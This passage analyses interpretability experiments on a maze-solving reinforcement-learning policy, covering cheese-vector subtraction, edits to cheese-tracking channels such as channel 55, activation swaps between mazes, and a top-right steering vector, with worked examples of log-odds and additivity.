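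The two accounts could also differ in whether the mouse's priorities change as it moves. An agent with a fixed utility function shouldn't set off for the cheese and then turn back halfway unless it has learned something new, and this mouse sees the whole maze from the start. Context-gated influences could make it turn back, because their strengths change with its position. The team suspected that the mouse's priorities do change this way, but conceded that data from decision squares alone can't show it, because a mouse that will later change its mind can look exactly like one with a fixed but complicated utility function at the decision square. Arrow plots could reveal such reversals.

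The corner influence could be a vague pull up and to the right, which might explain the effect of the cheese's distance from the corner without gating. This would fit the seed 0 maze, where the mouse settles well below the corner. Suppose the cheese always adds 1 to the logit of the move towards it, and the vague pull adds 2 to the logit of the move towards the corner. If the cheese is near the corner, the pull might also add 1.5 to the logit of the cheese move. The log-odds of that move are then 1 + 1.5 − 2 = 0.5. If the cheese is far from the corner, the pull adds nothing to the cheese move, and the log-odds are 1 − 2 = −1. The mouse is therefore more likely to choose cheese near the corner, although the cheese influence is equally strong in both mazes.

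## Subtracting the cheese vector

A regression on random mazes can't fully separate the effects of distances that rise and fall together. Editing the activations can isolate an influence more cleanly, because the walls, cheese and mouse stay in place. Turner suggested the first edit the team tried, which was to find what the cheese adds to the network's activations and subtract it. Earlier work on "truth vectors" in language models inspired the suggestion.

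### Computing and applying the vector

The team makes two pictures of the same maze, one with cheese and one without, both with the mouse on its starting square in the bottom-left corner. They run the network on each picture and record the activations at the edited layer. The cheese vector is the difference:

V(m, c) = Activ(m, c, x₀) − Activ(m, ∅, x₀)

Here m is the wall layout, c is the cheese's square, x₀ is the mouse's starting square, and ∅ means there is no cheese.

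Whenever the network then chooses a move in that maze, the team adds α times the vector at the edited layer and lets the remaining layers run as usual. If the mouse is on square x, the new activations are

Activ′(m, c, x) = Activ(m, c, x) + α · V(m, c)

Mini and colleagues point out that the edit amounts to a custom bias term, a constant that the layer adds regardless of its input. They also looked for a better value of α than 1 or −1, but found none that made an appreciable difference.

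The researchers illustrate the arithmetic with an imaginary network that has only two hidden-layer activations. With the mouse at the start, the activations are (1, 3) with cheese and (0, 2) without, so the cheese vector is their difference, (1, 1). Later, the mouse is in the top-right corner with the cheese still present, and the activations are (0, 0). Subtracting the cheese vector gives (−1, −1), which the network uses to compute its move.

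At first sight this seems to delete the cheese by simple algebra, since "with cheese" minus the difference between "with" and "without" leaves "without". That is exactly what happens on the starting square, so the mouse's first move after the edit is always the one it would make in a maze with no cheese. On every other square, the team is subtracting a vector that it computed for a different mouse position. Let D(x) be what the cheese adds to the activations when the mouse is on square x:

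D(x) = Activ(m, c, x) − Activ(m, ∅, x)

The cheese vector is D(x₀), so subtracting it gives

Activ′(m, c, x) = Activ(m, ∅, x) + [D(x) − D(x₀)]

The bracket is the error, the amount by which the edited activations differ from those of a maze with no cheese. In the two-number example, suppose that when the mouse is in the top-right corner, removing the cheese would change the activations from (0, 0) to (−1, 0). The cheese then adds (1, 0) in that position, but the edit subtracts (1, 1), so the second activation is 1 too low.

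The error has the same form as an interaction term, but it is measured in activations instead of log-odds, and the two factors are the cheese's presence and the mouse's position instead of two edits. If these factors contribute additively to the edited layer's activations, the error is zero and subtracting the vector has the same effect as removing the cheese.

### The effect on the mouse's choice

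Mini and colleagues tested the subtraction in the mazes with seeds 0 to 99, computing a new vector for each maze. At the decision square, the median probability of the move towards the cheese fell from 0.81 to 0.03. The move towards the corner became much more likely, and the probability of doing anything else, such as standing still or turning back, hardly changed. The probability of the cheese move rose noticeably in only one maze, by 0.005.

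The small change in the other moves suggests that the mouse could still find its way. The team also tried replacing the cheese vector with random numbers of similar size. The arrows became small and scattered, and the policy was somewhat incoherent. So a disturbance of this size isn't enough by itself to make the mouse skip the cheese and head competently for the corner.

The random vector is a fairly weak control, however. The cheese vector is zero wherever the cheese can't affect the edited layer, while random numbers added across the layer disturb every part of the maze. A cheese vector from another maze is a better comparison because it has the same kind of structure. Subtracting the seed 0 maze's cheese vector in the seed 3 maze had no visible effect.

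The mouse's behaviour after the edit also resembles its behaviour in mazes without cheese. Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested one of the networks from the goal misgeneralization study on mazes with the cheese removed. In one maze, the network chose up with more than 80 per cent probability. In another, where the mouse could go up or left but only left brought it closer to the corner, the network chose left with 96 per cent probability. These are single examples, but they suggest that the mouse still heads for the corner when there is no cheese.

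The median log-odds of the cheese move against all other moves fall from ln(0.81/0.19) = 1.45 to ln(0.03/0.97) = −3.48, or from odds of about 4 to 1 in favour to about 32 to 1 against. Because 0.03 is a rounded probability, the second log-odds value could be anywhere from −3.66 to −3.32.

The difference between these medians, 4.93, is not necessarily the median effect of the edit. For example, three mazes might have log-odds of 1, 1.5 and 5 before the edit and −3.5, −5 and −3 after it. The median log-odds would fall by 5, from 1.5 to −3.5, but the falls in the individual mazes would be 4.5, 6.5 and 8, with a median of 6.5. Estimating the median effect would require the log-odds before and after the edit in each maze.

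Even so, an effect of roughly this size is large enough for a serious test of additivity. It would also be an estimate of the strength of the cheese influence if nothing else in the network responded to the edit. But if the corner influence grows stronger when the network detects no cheese, that increase causes part of the fall.

### Adding the vector does almost nothing

When the team added the cheese vector by setting α to +1, the probability of the cheese move hardly changed. This didn't fit their first guess, that the vector represented a general motivation to get cheese. Under that guess, subtracting the vector would weaken the motivation and adding it would strengthen it.

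If the effect were proportional, adding the vector would have raised the log-odds of the cheese move by as much as subtracting it lowers them, from 1.45 to 6.38, and the probability from 0.81 to 0.998. In a maze where the mouse was evenly split, the probability would have risen from 0.5 to 0.993. These figures rely on the difference between medians, so they are only illustrative, but the probabilities had room to rise, and even a much smaller increase would have shown up.

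The team's failure to find a better α is weaker evidence against the vector acting like a dial. Subtracting the vector twice should lower the log-odds to −8.41, but the probability would only drop from 0.03 to 0.0002, which is too small a difference to see in a plot of probabilities.

Adding the vector must have an effect if the maze has no cheese to begin with. On the starting square, the definition of the vector guarantees this:

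Activ(m, ∅, x₀) + V(m, c) = Activ(m, c, x₀)

Adding the vector to the activations of the cheese-free maze therefore gives exactly the activations of the maze with cheese. Along the direction of the vector, the network's response is steep between "no cheese" and "cheese" and almost flat between "cheese" and "cheese plus another cheese vector". If the unedited network already detects the cheese about as well as it can, one would expect the effect to change from strong to none exactly where the coefficient is zero, though one reader of Turner's follow-up post found this surprising.

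A single ReLU can produce this pattern. Suppose the cheese signal is 0 without cheese, 1 with cheese and 2 with cheese plus the vector. Suppose also that a unit that pushes the mouse towards the corner computes ReLU(1 − signal). Its output is 1 without cheese and 0 in the other two cases, so removing the signal switches the unit on and doubling it changes nothing. Another of Turner's readers suggested an explanation of this kind, in which the network responds almost linearly over part of the range and not at all beyond it. Nobody has identified the units responsible in the maze network.

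Turner found that adding the vector does increase cheese-seeking in the seed 0 maze for the network trained with cheese in the top-right 6 by 6 region, so the flatness isn't a general feature of the architecture.

### Hiding the cheese at one location

Peli Grietzer, one of the paper's lead authors, proposed that the vector affects the network's ability to detect cheese at a particular place in the picture. In his account, subtracting the vector signals to later layers that no cheese is there, and adding it strengthens the signal that cheese is there. If the network already detects the cheese clearly, the stronger signal makes no difference.

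This hypothesis predicts that a vector from one maze should work in another maze with different walls if the cheese is in the same place. If the vector instead captured a general motivation for cheese, it should work wherever the cheese is. The team found that the vector from seed 0 also made the mouse ignore cheese in the maze with seed 795, which has a different layout but cheese in the same position. A vector often worked in other mazes if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position, and usually failed otherwise. The team judged this from arrow plots and did not measure success rates.

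Two squares in the maze are only about 1.3 positions in a 16 by 16 channel, so with a small displacement the subtracted signal still mostly overlaps the real one. This is probably why the match doesn't have to be exact.

The transfer to seed 795 is also evidence that the vector depends little on the walls around the cheese. Any effect the walls have on how the network represents the cheese is the same when the team computes and subtracts the vector in one maze, but may differ when they subtract it in another. However, the team shows only one such pair of mazes in detail.

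A more direct test compares two sets of arrows for the same maze, one with the cheese removed from the image and one with the cheese present and its vector subtracted. Mini and colleagues found that the two sets were nearly identical for seeds 0 and 12 but not for seed 7, and they report that a few mazes are like seed 7. They conclude that hiding the cheese is an important approximation to what the vector does, but not a complete account.

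Even if the arrows matched perfectly, the probabilities behind them could still differ somewhat. The team's descriptions also vary. In their first account, they say that subtracting the vector does not make the policy act as if it can't see the cheese, but then they show a maze where the policy acts almost exactly that way. Turner later called the vector the "cheese-hiding vector".

### Why the subtraction comes close to removing the cheese

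A reader of the first account found the result unsurprising. If the team computed the cheese vector from the picture's pixels instead of from activations, subtracting it would remove the cheese from the picture, and the mouse would behave as if there were none. The reader expected much the same at later layers, as long as the network was still mostly decoding the picture. The layer where subtraction stopped working would be where the network had started to plan its moves.

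The objection holds for pixels because the cheese changes almost the same pixels by the same amounts wherever the mouse is. In the notation above, D(x) and D(x₀) are equal, so the error is zero. At the edited layer, D(x) and D(x₀) can differ, but the network's structure limits where they can do so.

Mini and colleagues calculated that cheese in the middle of the picture can affect only about 10 by 10 positions in each channel. The mouse has a similarly limited reach. If the cheese can't affect an activation in the edited layer, it adds nothing there for any mouse position, so D is zero and the subtraction leaves that activation unchanged. If the cheese can affect the activation but the mouse can't from either its current square or its starting square, the cheese adds the same amount in both cases and the subtraction removes it exactly. Errors are possible only in activations that can be affected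 by both the cheese and the mouse on one of those two squares.

The edit should therefore almost restore the cheese-free activations when both the mouse and its starting square are far from the cheese. This is an inference from the network's structure, and the team did not measure it. Ten positions in a channel correspond to about 16 squares in the maze, so the overlap disappears completely only when the cheese is about 16 squares away, horizontally or vertically, which is possible only in the larger mazes.

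An overlap doesn't guarantee a large error either. If an activation in the shared region adds 2 from the cheese and 1 from the mouse, the cheese still contributes 2 wherever the mouse is. The error comes from ReLUs and max poolings that respond to both. Suppose a ReLU receives the sum of those two contributions minus 2.5. It outputs 0.5 when both the cheese and the mouse are nearby and 0 when only the cheese is. A vector computed with the mouse far away would contain 0 for this activation, so subtracting it would leave the 0.5 when the mouse came close.

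The mismatch in seed 7 fits this reasoning. That maze is only 5 by 5 squares, so the mouse is never more than four squares from the cheese in either direction, and their areas of influence always overlap. But one small maze is weak evidence, and the team did not report how the mismatch varies with distance. A simple test would be to measure the error at every square and check whether it shrinks with the mouse's distance from the cheese.

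The argument implies that the subtraction should work at least as well before the edited layer, where signals have spread less and the cheese and the mouse should overlap less. That doesn't fit well with what Turner remembers. He subtracted the vector at every available layer and kept the only one that, as far as he could recall, gave interesting results. He thought the vector didn't really work elsewhere, but he hadn't checked recently.

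Part of the explanation may be that many layers lie inside residual blocks. Editing a convolution there doesn't change the block's input, which still contains the cheese signal and is added back in after the edit. This can't explain a failure at the output of an earlier residual block, because everything the later layers receive passes through that output. If subtraction really fails there, the explanation that subtracting the vector hides the cheese is incomplete.

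Trim and Grayston looked in early layers for channels that respond specifically to the cheese. They found none in the first convolution or in a convolution in the second Impala block, though they did find channels in the second block that were active near the mouse. The early layers must still carry information about the cheese, since later layers have no other access to the image. The cheese vector doesn't need a dedicated channel to capture this information, because it includes every change the cheese causes, even if the change is spread thinly over many channels.

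The reader's proposed test for planning also has a problem at late layers. As signals spread through the network, the cheese and the mouse come to affect more of the same activations, whether or not the network is planning. A failure at a late layer could therefore mean only that the network has mixed the two signals.

### Perception or motivation

Another reader raised a related objection to the team's use of the phrase "cheese-seeking motivation" when discussing one of the channels that track the cheese. The channel might simply encode the network's belief about where the cheese is. Moving the cheese should change that belief before anything else.

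Turner replied that changing where the network "thinks" the cheese is would count as changing its motivation. By "cheese-seeking motivation", he meant the part of the network's computation that attracts the mouse to a target location, which tracks the cheese when there is any. He argued that any motivation, at a low enough level, consists of operations that don't look motivational. Grietzer gave a different reason. Several channels encode the cheese's location, but they seem to start different computations, each encouraging the mouse to pursue the cheese under slightly different conditions. He described the channels as perceptual gates to these computations.

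The reader accepted that motivation must be made of simpler parts, but doubted that editing beliefs would remain a reliable way to control more capable agents. If an agent makes complicated plans, changing its beliefs could have unforeseeable consequences. Changing its values might be more reliable. Turner agreed, and said he was more interested in understanding how learned motivations are structured than in controlling advanced systems this way.

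Under Turner's definition, the cheese vector can affect both perception and motivation. The evidence about transfer counts against a single, location-independent desire for cheese. But it can't show whether the vector affects perception or motivation, because a signal meaning "go to this square" would transfer between mazes in the same way as one meaning "there is cheese on this square".

Probes could help to show how subtracting the cheese vector changes the mouse's behavior. Researchers could train a probe to detect cheese from a later layer's activations in the unedited network, then use it while subtracting the vector. If the probe no longer detected the cheese, the edit would have hidden it. If the probe still detected the cheese while the mouse ignored it, the edit would have acted on something closer to motivation.

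Subtracting the cheese vector may reduce the policy's motivation for cheese or hide the cheese from it, and which one it does affects how well the edit can be used to test additive composition. In the additive formula, reducing the motivation would lower only the cheese gate g₁. Hiding the cheese would change the situation s, which every gate depends on, including the corner's, so combining the subtraction with a corner vector could produce an interaction even in a perfectly additive network.

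## Moving the target by editing cheese-tracking channels

Subtracting the cheese vector changes many of the edited layer's channels. To find out which ones mattered, Grietzer looked through the affected channels using a maze editor that Mini had built and a display from Turner that redrew the activations whenever someone moved the cheese. Channel 55 stood out because its values were around 0.6 at the cheese and mostly negative elsewhere, at around −0.2.

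Grietzer then set the whole channel to zero in dozens of mazes. The mouse's attraction to the cheese became slightly but reliably weaker, and nothing else about its behaviour seemed to change. Grietzer and Turner next inspected all 128 channels by eye and found eleven whose positive values moved with the cheese: 7, 8, 42, 44, 55, 77, 82, 88, 89, 99 and 113. Mini and colleagues call these the cheese-tracking channels.

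A convolution applies the same filter everywhere, so any channel that responds strongly to cheese will follow it around the maze. The eleven channels are the ones whose response is clear enough for a person to see, and others may carry fainter or more spread-out information. The open-field study of this network supports this. Its probes needed more than 50 activations to detect cheese reliably in the first Impala block, but only one at the edited layer, wherever the cheese was. An activation that is positive only when the cheese is nearby would miss most cheese positions, so the layer probably also contains another kind of cheese signal.

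### Setting one activation

Turner suspected that moving the positive values in channel 55 would move the mouse, but forgot to write down a prediction before trying it. The edit sets one activation in the channel to +5.5 every time the network chooses a move, and leaves the other 32,767 activations in the layer unchanged. The target is the part of the maze corresponding to the edited position. Each position covers about 1.6 maze squares in each direction, so the targeting is approximate.

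In many mazes the mouse walks to the target and ignores the real cheese. In the seed 0 maze, the edit works reliably when the target is in the top half and less well when it is in the bottom half. For the largest mazes, a team member guessed that editing about eleven activations would succeed half the time for the top-left corner and 14 per cent of the time for the bottom-right. The team tuned the value of 5.5 by hand on seed 0, so successes in other mazes are better evidence than successes in that one.

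The channel's negative values seem to matter little. Replacing the entire channel with −0.2 everywhere except at the target barely changed how readily the mouse went to the target. The mouse was slightly less attracted to the real cheese, presumably because the replacement had erased the positive values there. The next residual block begins with a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, so they can influence the mouse only through the residual addition that bypasses that block. The same ReLU leaves 5.5 unchanged, so if the network's response to a large edit levels off, it must do so in later layers.

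A value of 5.5 is about nine times what real cheese produces in channel 55. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that common editing methods often push a network into internal states that it never reaches on its own. Some of these states are harmless, but others activate normally inactive pathways. The resulting behaviour can then seem to confirm a hypothesis about how the network normally works, even though a different mechanism produced it. The edit gives people some control over the mouse, whatever pathway it uses, but it is weaker evidence that channel 55 steers the mouse in an unedited network, where the channel's values are far smaller.

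### Swapping activations between mazes

The resampling tests use only values the network itself produces. The researchers run the network on one maze, record the values of the eleven channels, and substitute them while the network chooses a move in another maze. If the channels carry only the cheese's location, values from a maze with different walls but the cheese in the same place should have no effect. Values from a maze with the cheese elsewhere should make the mouse behave as if its own cheese had moved.

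Mini and colleagues tried this swap at the decision squares of 200 mazes. It changed the most probable move in 40 per cent of the mazes when the cheese locations differed and in 11 per cent when they matched. The gap is much too large to be sampling noise, so the channels affect the mouse largely through the cheese's location. But under the strict hypothesis the second figure would be zero, so the channels must also carry other information that affects its moves, such as the position of nearby walls.

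The 40 per cent figure does not measure how much of the mouse's cheese-seeking depends on these channels. The new cheese location may lie in the same direction from the decision square as the old one, or the mouse may already have been heading for the corner, in which case a signal for cheese in an unattractive place would not make it turn.

A second test measured how much the swap changed move probabilities, averaged over every open square. The team ran it on the first 30 mazes, with eleven other randomly chosen channels as a control. The team also compared channel 55 alone with a randomly chosen channel, 52.

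| Channels swapped | Same cheese location | Random cheese location |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |
| Channel 55 | 0.18% | 0.31% |
| Channel 52 | 0.06% | 0.06% |

The cheese's location matters when swapping the cheese-tracking channels, but hardly at all for the others. But a swap with matching cheese still produces 70 per cent as much change as a swap with random cheese, and it disturbs the mouse more than swapping the control channels does. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that these results are weaker than they would expect if the hypothesis were entirely accurate. They suspect they chose channels with an unusually large influence on the mouse's moves, so any change to them has a larger effect. Channels 55 and 52 fit that explanation, since swapping channel 55 has three times the effect of swapping channel 52 even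 when the cheese matches. A better control would use channels with the same overall influence.

The average also obscures the changes that matter most. In a maze with 100 open squares, a complete reversal at the decision square, from certainly taking the cheese path to certainly taking the other, adds only one percentage point. Tiny changes spread across the corridor squares can add as much without altering where the mouse ends up. One reader suggested weighting each square by how often the mouse would visit it in the long run. The procedure may also have weakened the result. The paper describes giving each channel its own replacement maze, so in the random condition the eleven channels could represent the cheese in eleven different locations.

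Resampling can also produce unnatural states. Grant and colleagues give an example in which a network's natural states fill a disc of radius r. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) are both on its edge, but taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives (r, r), which is outside it. In the maze network, resampling combines values for the eleven channels from one maze with values for the remaining 117 from another, and there may be no real picture that produces that combination.

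### How likely the mouse is to reach a target

To compare edits across whole mazes, the team needed a score for each target square. A long path is less probable than a short one even if the mouse is equally decisive at every step, so the score, called the normalized path probability, takes the geometric mean:

P(target) = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Here n is the number of steps on the shortest path from the start to the target, and each p is the probability that the mouse takes the correct next step. The team removed the cheese from each maze to reduce the variance, then aimed the edit at each open square in turn.

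In 13 by 13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 when the team edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when it set one activation in each of the eleven channels to +1.0. If every step of a ten-step path had a probability of 0.647, the mouse would walk it without a wrong move or pause with probability 0.647¹⁰, or about 1.3 per cent. At 0.695 per step, that probability would be about 2.6 per cent, so a modest difference in the score can double the chance of a direct walk.

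These percentages are not success rates, however, because a mouse that steps forward with probability 0.647 and otherwise stands still will eventually reach the target, even if it is unlikely to walk there directly. The averages also hide how much the target squares differ. If half the targets scored 0.95 and half 0.344, the average would still be 0.647, but the chance of a direct ten-step walk would be 60 per cent for the first half and practically zero for the second.

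The score is also insensitive to a single crucial choice. Suppose nine steps of a ten-step path each have a probability of 0.95, and the tenth is a fork. If the correct turn at the fork has a probability of 0.9, the path scores 0.94. If that probability drops to 0.1, the path scores 0.76, even though the mouse misses the correct turn 90% of the time.

Putting real cheese on the target square raised the scores more than any of the edits did. Mini and colleagues infer that the network has cheese-seeking mechanisms beyond the eleven channels. That is likely, but the edits could also have fallen short because they imitate the effect of real cheese poorly, even if the eleven channels were the only route. Real cheese produces a patch of activations with a particular shape in each channel, while the edit replaces one number per channel with a round figure. Copying in the eleven channels' complete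 patterns from a maze with cheese at the target, and scoring the result in the same way, would help to separate the two explanations.

### Why distant targets are harder to reach

Squares are harder targets the farther they are from the mouse's usual route, which runs from the start to the top-right corner. For an edit of seven of the channels, the average score is about 0.9 for targets on this route. It drops below 0.3 for targets 25 steps away along the corridors, then levels off at around 0.2.

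Two obvious explanations both predict falling scores. The corner might exert a constant pull that the mouse has to overcome on every step away from the usual route, while the target's pull stays the same wherever the target is. The maze has no loops, so every step beyond the fork towards the target is also a step away from the corner, and a target far off the route needs many steps against the corner's pull. Alternatively, a gate might weaken the target's pull when the target is in an unfavourable place.

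The two explanations predict different benefits from the edit. Suppose the mouse has two possible moves at each square, the corner adds 2 to the logit of the move towards it, and the edit adds 1 to the logit of the move towards the target. Suppose also that the first ten steps to every target follow the usual route, where the same move leads towards both the corner and the target. The probability of the correct step is then 0.88 without the edit and 0.95 with it. Beyond the fork, where the corner and the target require different moves, the edit raises the probability from 0.12 to 0.27. In the last column of the table, the amount the edit adds to the logit instead falls to 0.5 for targets ten steps off the route and to 0.1 for targets thirty steps off it.

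| Steps off the route | Score without edit | Score with constant target pull | Ratio | Ratio if target pull fades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.62 | 1.38 | 1.38 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.51 | 1.56 | 1.27 |
| 30 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 1.88 | 1.07 |

If the pulls are constant, the ratio of edited to unedited scores keeps rising, because the edit helps most on steps where the mouse would otherwise almost certainly go the other way. The ratio would rise even faster if the corner's pull grew with distance, and it falls again only if the target's pull weakens.

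In Mini and colleagues' plot, this ratio peaks at about 5 for targets near the usual route and declines with distance, though it stays above 1 throughout. So on average the edit makes the mouse more likely to reach targets at every distance, but it helps less with distant ones. That pattern fits a gate better than it fits two constant pulls.

The ratio is an average over many squares, so a few squares with tiny unedited scores can dominate it. Very distant targets exist only in large mazes, where all the edits work less well, so some of the decline may be due to maze size. The gate might depend on the target's distance from the mouse rather than its distance from the route. The target is far from the mouse at the start of a long walk, and in the open-field experiment cheese hardly affected the mouse at a distance.

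Whatever the gate depends on, at least part of it must come after the edited layer. The team planted the same value of 5.5 in channel 55 at every target, and distant targets were still harder to reach. If the gate came only from channel 55 responding more weakly to cheese in unfavourable places, planting equal values would have removed the difference. The swaps between mazes are also consistent with a later gate. When the team took the eleven channels from a maze with cheese in the bottom-right, the mouse usually went to the top-right corner, much as it often does when real cheese is far from there.

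None of this is evidence against additive composition, because the gate g₁(s) in the formula can weaken one pull depending on the target's location, as long as the weakened pull still adds to the corner's pull.

### Many small edits and one large one

The edits compared so far differ in size as well as in the number of channels. With the values the team chose, the scores come out in the order of the last column:

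| Channels edited | Value in each | Sum of values | Length as a vector | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel 55 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | Lowest |
| Seven "effective" channels | 2.3 | 16.1 | 6.1 | Middle |
| All eleven | 1.0 | 11.0 | 3.3 | Highest |

The edit with the shortest vector works best, so spreading a change over many channels works better than concentrating it in one. If the network responded in proportion to each edit, enlarging the channel 55 edit would make it equally effective. But the team had already tuned that edit's size to retarget the mouse as well as possible, so a larger value presumably didn't help.

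One explanation is saturation. Suppose each channel's contribution to the target pull equals its activation up to 1 and stays at 1 beyond that. Setting one channel to 5.5 would then contribute 1, while setting eleven channels to 1 would contribute 11. The contributions would add exactly across channels, even though each channel's contribution is not proportional to its edit. The score rose only from 0.647 to 0.695, far less than elevenfold, but it is not a log-odds and doesn't measure the pull directly.

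Another possible explanation is that channel 55 attracts the mouse in some parts of the maze and another channel does so elsewhere, so editing both covers more targets, with or without saturation. The published averages are too coarse to tell these explanations apart. That would require editing each channel alone at several strengths, then editing pairs, and comparing the log-odds at the same squares.

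Setting channel 55 to zero barely weakens the mouse's pursuit of cheese, since ten other channels still track the cheese. But putting a large value in channel 55 on an empty square can send the mouse across the maze, because it creates a signal where there was none. The cheese vector, by contrast, has its strong effect when subtracted, because subtraction acts on all the channels at once.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) also describes duplicate channels, in a recurrent network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets. Three of its channels are active on squares that the player will leave by moving left, and four on squares it will leave by moving down. These channels represent planned moves rather than a destination, but in both this network and the maze network, silencing a single channel could make its role look smaller than it is.

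### Belief or motivation

CatGoddess, an Alignment Forum commenter, suggested that channel 55 encodes a belief and not a motivation. This view easily explains retargeting, because a mouse with a false belief about the cheese's location would walk to the wrong square. It would also ignore cheese it falsely believed was there in the same places where it ignores real cheese.

Grietzer's reply that the channels act as gates to different cheese-seeking computations can be tested. If the eleven channels were interchangeable copies of one belief, a target planted in any of them should attract the mouse in the same parts of the maze, perhaps with different strength. Channel 88 does act much like channel 55, but channel 42's influence seems confined to certain parts of the maze, possibly including the top-right corner. Mini also compared channels 42 and 55 using integrated gradients, which estimates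 an activation's contribution to the output by adding up the output's sensitivity to that activation as it moves from a baseline to its actual value. The results suggested that later layers use the two channels differently.

This supports Grietzer's view of the computations that follow the channels, but it mostly doesn't contradict CatGoddess's description of the channels themselves, since several motives can depend on the same belief. The evidence is also weak, because the team couldn't reliably steer the mouse with channel 42 and said it did not yet deeply understand how later layers use any of the eleven channels.

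If Grietzer is right, the cheese influence in the additive formula consists of smaller influences, each with its own gate. Planting one target in channel 55 and a different one in channel 42, first separately and then together, would give an interaction term for two parts of the same motivation. It would also show whether the mouse can still find its way when its cheese channels disagree. The team pointed out that conflicting signals from channels 55 and 88 could have seriously damaged navigation if the network used the cheese to work out where the top-right was.

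## Adding a top-right vector and combining it with the cheese vector

All the edits so far act on the mouse's pursuit of cheese. To test whether two influences add up, the team also needed an edit that acts on the pull towards the corner. Turner looked for a second steering vector in January 2023 but didn't find one. Later, a sceptical teammate said the maze network should have more than one such vector if the technique was as general as Turner hoped. Turner agreed, and decided to become much more pessimistic about the technique if he didn't find another within a day. After five minutes' thought he had an idea that he gave a 30 per cent chance of working at the first attempt, and it did.

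The idea relied on Grietzer's observation that the mouse is more strongly drawn to the top right when the top-right-most square it can reach is close to the extreme top-right corner.

### Making the vector

Turner uses two pictures of the same maze. One shows the original, and the other shows it with an added corridor to the extreme top-right. The mouse is on its starting square in both, and the cheese stays where it was. The corridor is necessary, because in Turner's experience an isolated open square in the corner doesn't work. The top-right vector is the difference between the activations at the edited layer:

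T(m, c) = Activ(m′, c, x₀) − Activ(m, c, x₀)

Here m′ is the wall layout with the corridor, and the other symbols mean the same as for the cheese vector. The team then adds α times T in the original maze, as with the cheese vector.

Mini and colleagues print a different formula in the main text of their paper:

F(m, c) = Activ(m, c, x₀) − Activ(m′, ∅, x₀)

This reverses the order of the two mazes and removes the cheese from the one with the corridor. But a caption in the same paper gives the order used in T, and Turner's post says the cheese is the same in both pictures.

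The results also fit T better than F. F equals V(m′, c) − T(m, c), where V(m′, c) is the cheese vector of the maze with the corridor and T(m, c) is the top-right vector. Adding F would therefore add a cheese vector and subtract a top-right vector, and neither edit has much effect alone. Mini and colleagues found that adding their vector had a strong effect, so the printed formula is probably a mistake.

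The difference matters when testing whether the two vectors combine. If the team had corrected only the sign, the vector would be T − V, and every edit meant to affect the corner alone would also hide the cheese. The joint edit would subtract the cheese signal twice.

### The effect on its own

Adding the top-right vector once makes the mouse in the seed 0 maze go all the way up to the corner instead of settling below it. Most of the changed arrows are in the upper-right quadrant. The vector also works in seeds 2 and 22 but has no effect in seed 1, a 3 by 3 maze. Turner found that smaller mazes usually respond less and didn't know why.

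Mini and colleagues measured the effect at the decision squares of 100 mazes. Adding the vector made the move towards the corner more likely, an effect they describe as strong. They plot the probabilities but don't give the medians in the text, so there is no exact number to compare with the cheese vector's.

Turner tried five coefficients in seed 0:

| Coefficient | Effect on the mouse's moves |
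|---|---|
| 0.5 | Minor changes |
| 1 | Strong attraction to the top-right corner |
| 5 | Up instead of down in the right-most column |
| 10 | Mostly unaffected, but more likely to go up in the right-most column |
| 20 | Much more likely to go down or left at every square |

The first three rows are compatible with a proportional response. Suppose the log-odds of up against down in the right-most column are −1 without the edit, and adding the vector once raises them to 2. If the response were proportional, adding half the vector would give 0.5 and adding five times the vector would give 14. The probability of going up would be 0.27 with no edit, 0.62 with half the vector, 0.88 with the whole vector and almost exactly 1 with five times the vector. The last two would be hard to tell apart in an arrow plot, although their log-odds differ by 12.

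The last row is incompatible with it. If adding the vector once pushes the mouse up and to the right, adding it twenty times should push the mouse harder in the same direction, but the mouse goes down or left. The same moves become more likely at every square, which suggests that such a large edit overwhelms the information about the walls and the mouse's position. This is an inference from the arrows, and nobody has traced what happens in the later layers.

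According to Turner, adding half the vector gives a little extra attraction, and adding it once or twice gives more. Mini and colleagues, however, found that tuning the coefficient made no appreciable difference, as with the cheese vector. The evidence that the coefficient controls the strength of attraction therefore comes mostly from one maze, between coefficients of 0.5 and 1.

### Why subtraction doesn't weaken the pull

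Subtracting the top-right vector has almost no effect in seeds 0 and 2, and it doesn't make the corner move less probable across the 100 mazes. The vector therefore fails the symmetry test. The cheese vector also fails it, but because adding it, rather than subtracting it, has little effect.

One commenter on Turner's post proposed a perceptual explanation, in which adding the vector creates a representation of a path to the corner where there was none. Subtracting the vector would then do nothing in a maze with no such path, because there would be no representation to remove.

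The definition of the vector guarantees that subtraction works in at least one place, which is the starting square of the maze with the corridor:

Activ(m′, c, x₀) − T(m, c) = Activ(m, c, x₀)

There, subtracting the vector gives exactly the activations of the original maze, where the pull towards the corner is generally weaker. The one-sidedness may therefore come less from the vector than from the test mazes, which already had cheese and mostly lacked a path to the extreme corner.

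Aryan Bhatt, who had given the team feedback and commented as abhatt349, was not convinced. Bhatt expected the network to use any representation of a path mainly to compute a general attraction to the top right, so subtracting that attraction should weaken it whether or not the maze has a path. The disagreement is about whether the edited layer is closer to representing a path or an attraction. Bhatt suggested that editing a later layer, where an attraction seems more likely to be represented, might weaken or eliminate the asymmetry.

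Bhatt also proposed plotting how the next few layers' output changes as the coefficient varies smoothly through zero. The failure of subtraction and the odd results at large coefficients are both signs that this curve isn't straight, and zero seems special only because the experimenters start there.

### Using one maze's vector in another

The vector from seed 0 also works in seed 2, where it takes the mouse past the cheese to the corner. In seed 28, the mouse stops a little short of the corner, and Turner describes the influence as "go up and then right".

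A vector from a small maze has a different effect. When Turner added the vector from seed 1 in the larger seed 60 maze, the mouse navigated competently to the middle. This is probably because the generator puts small mazes in the middle of the field, so the top-right corner of a 3 by 3 maze is near the centre of the picture. If the vector marks a place in the picture, it should attract the mouse to the centre of a larger maze.

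Mini and colleagues propose that the network tracks the "priority" of going to the top-right corner and that the vector raises this priority. The seed 60 result counts against the simplest version of that idea, because a vector that only raised the priority should send the mouse to the top-right corner of whichever maze it is in. But this is a single example, and a vector could encode both a location and a priority.

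### Both edits at once

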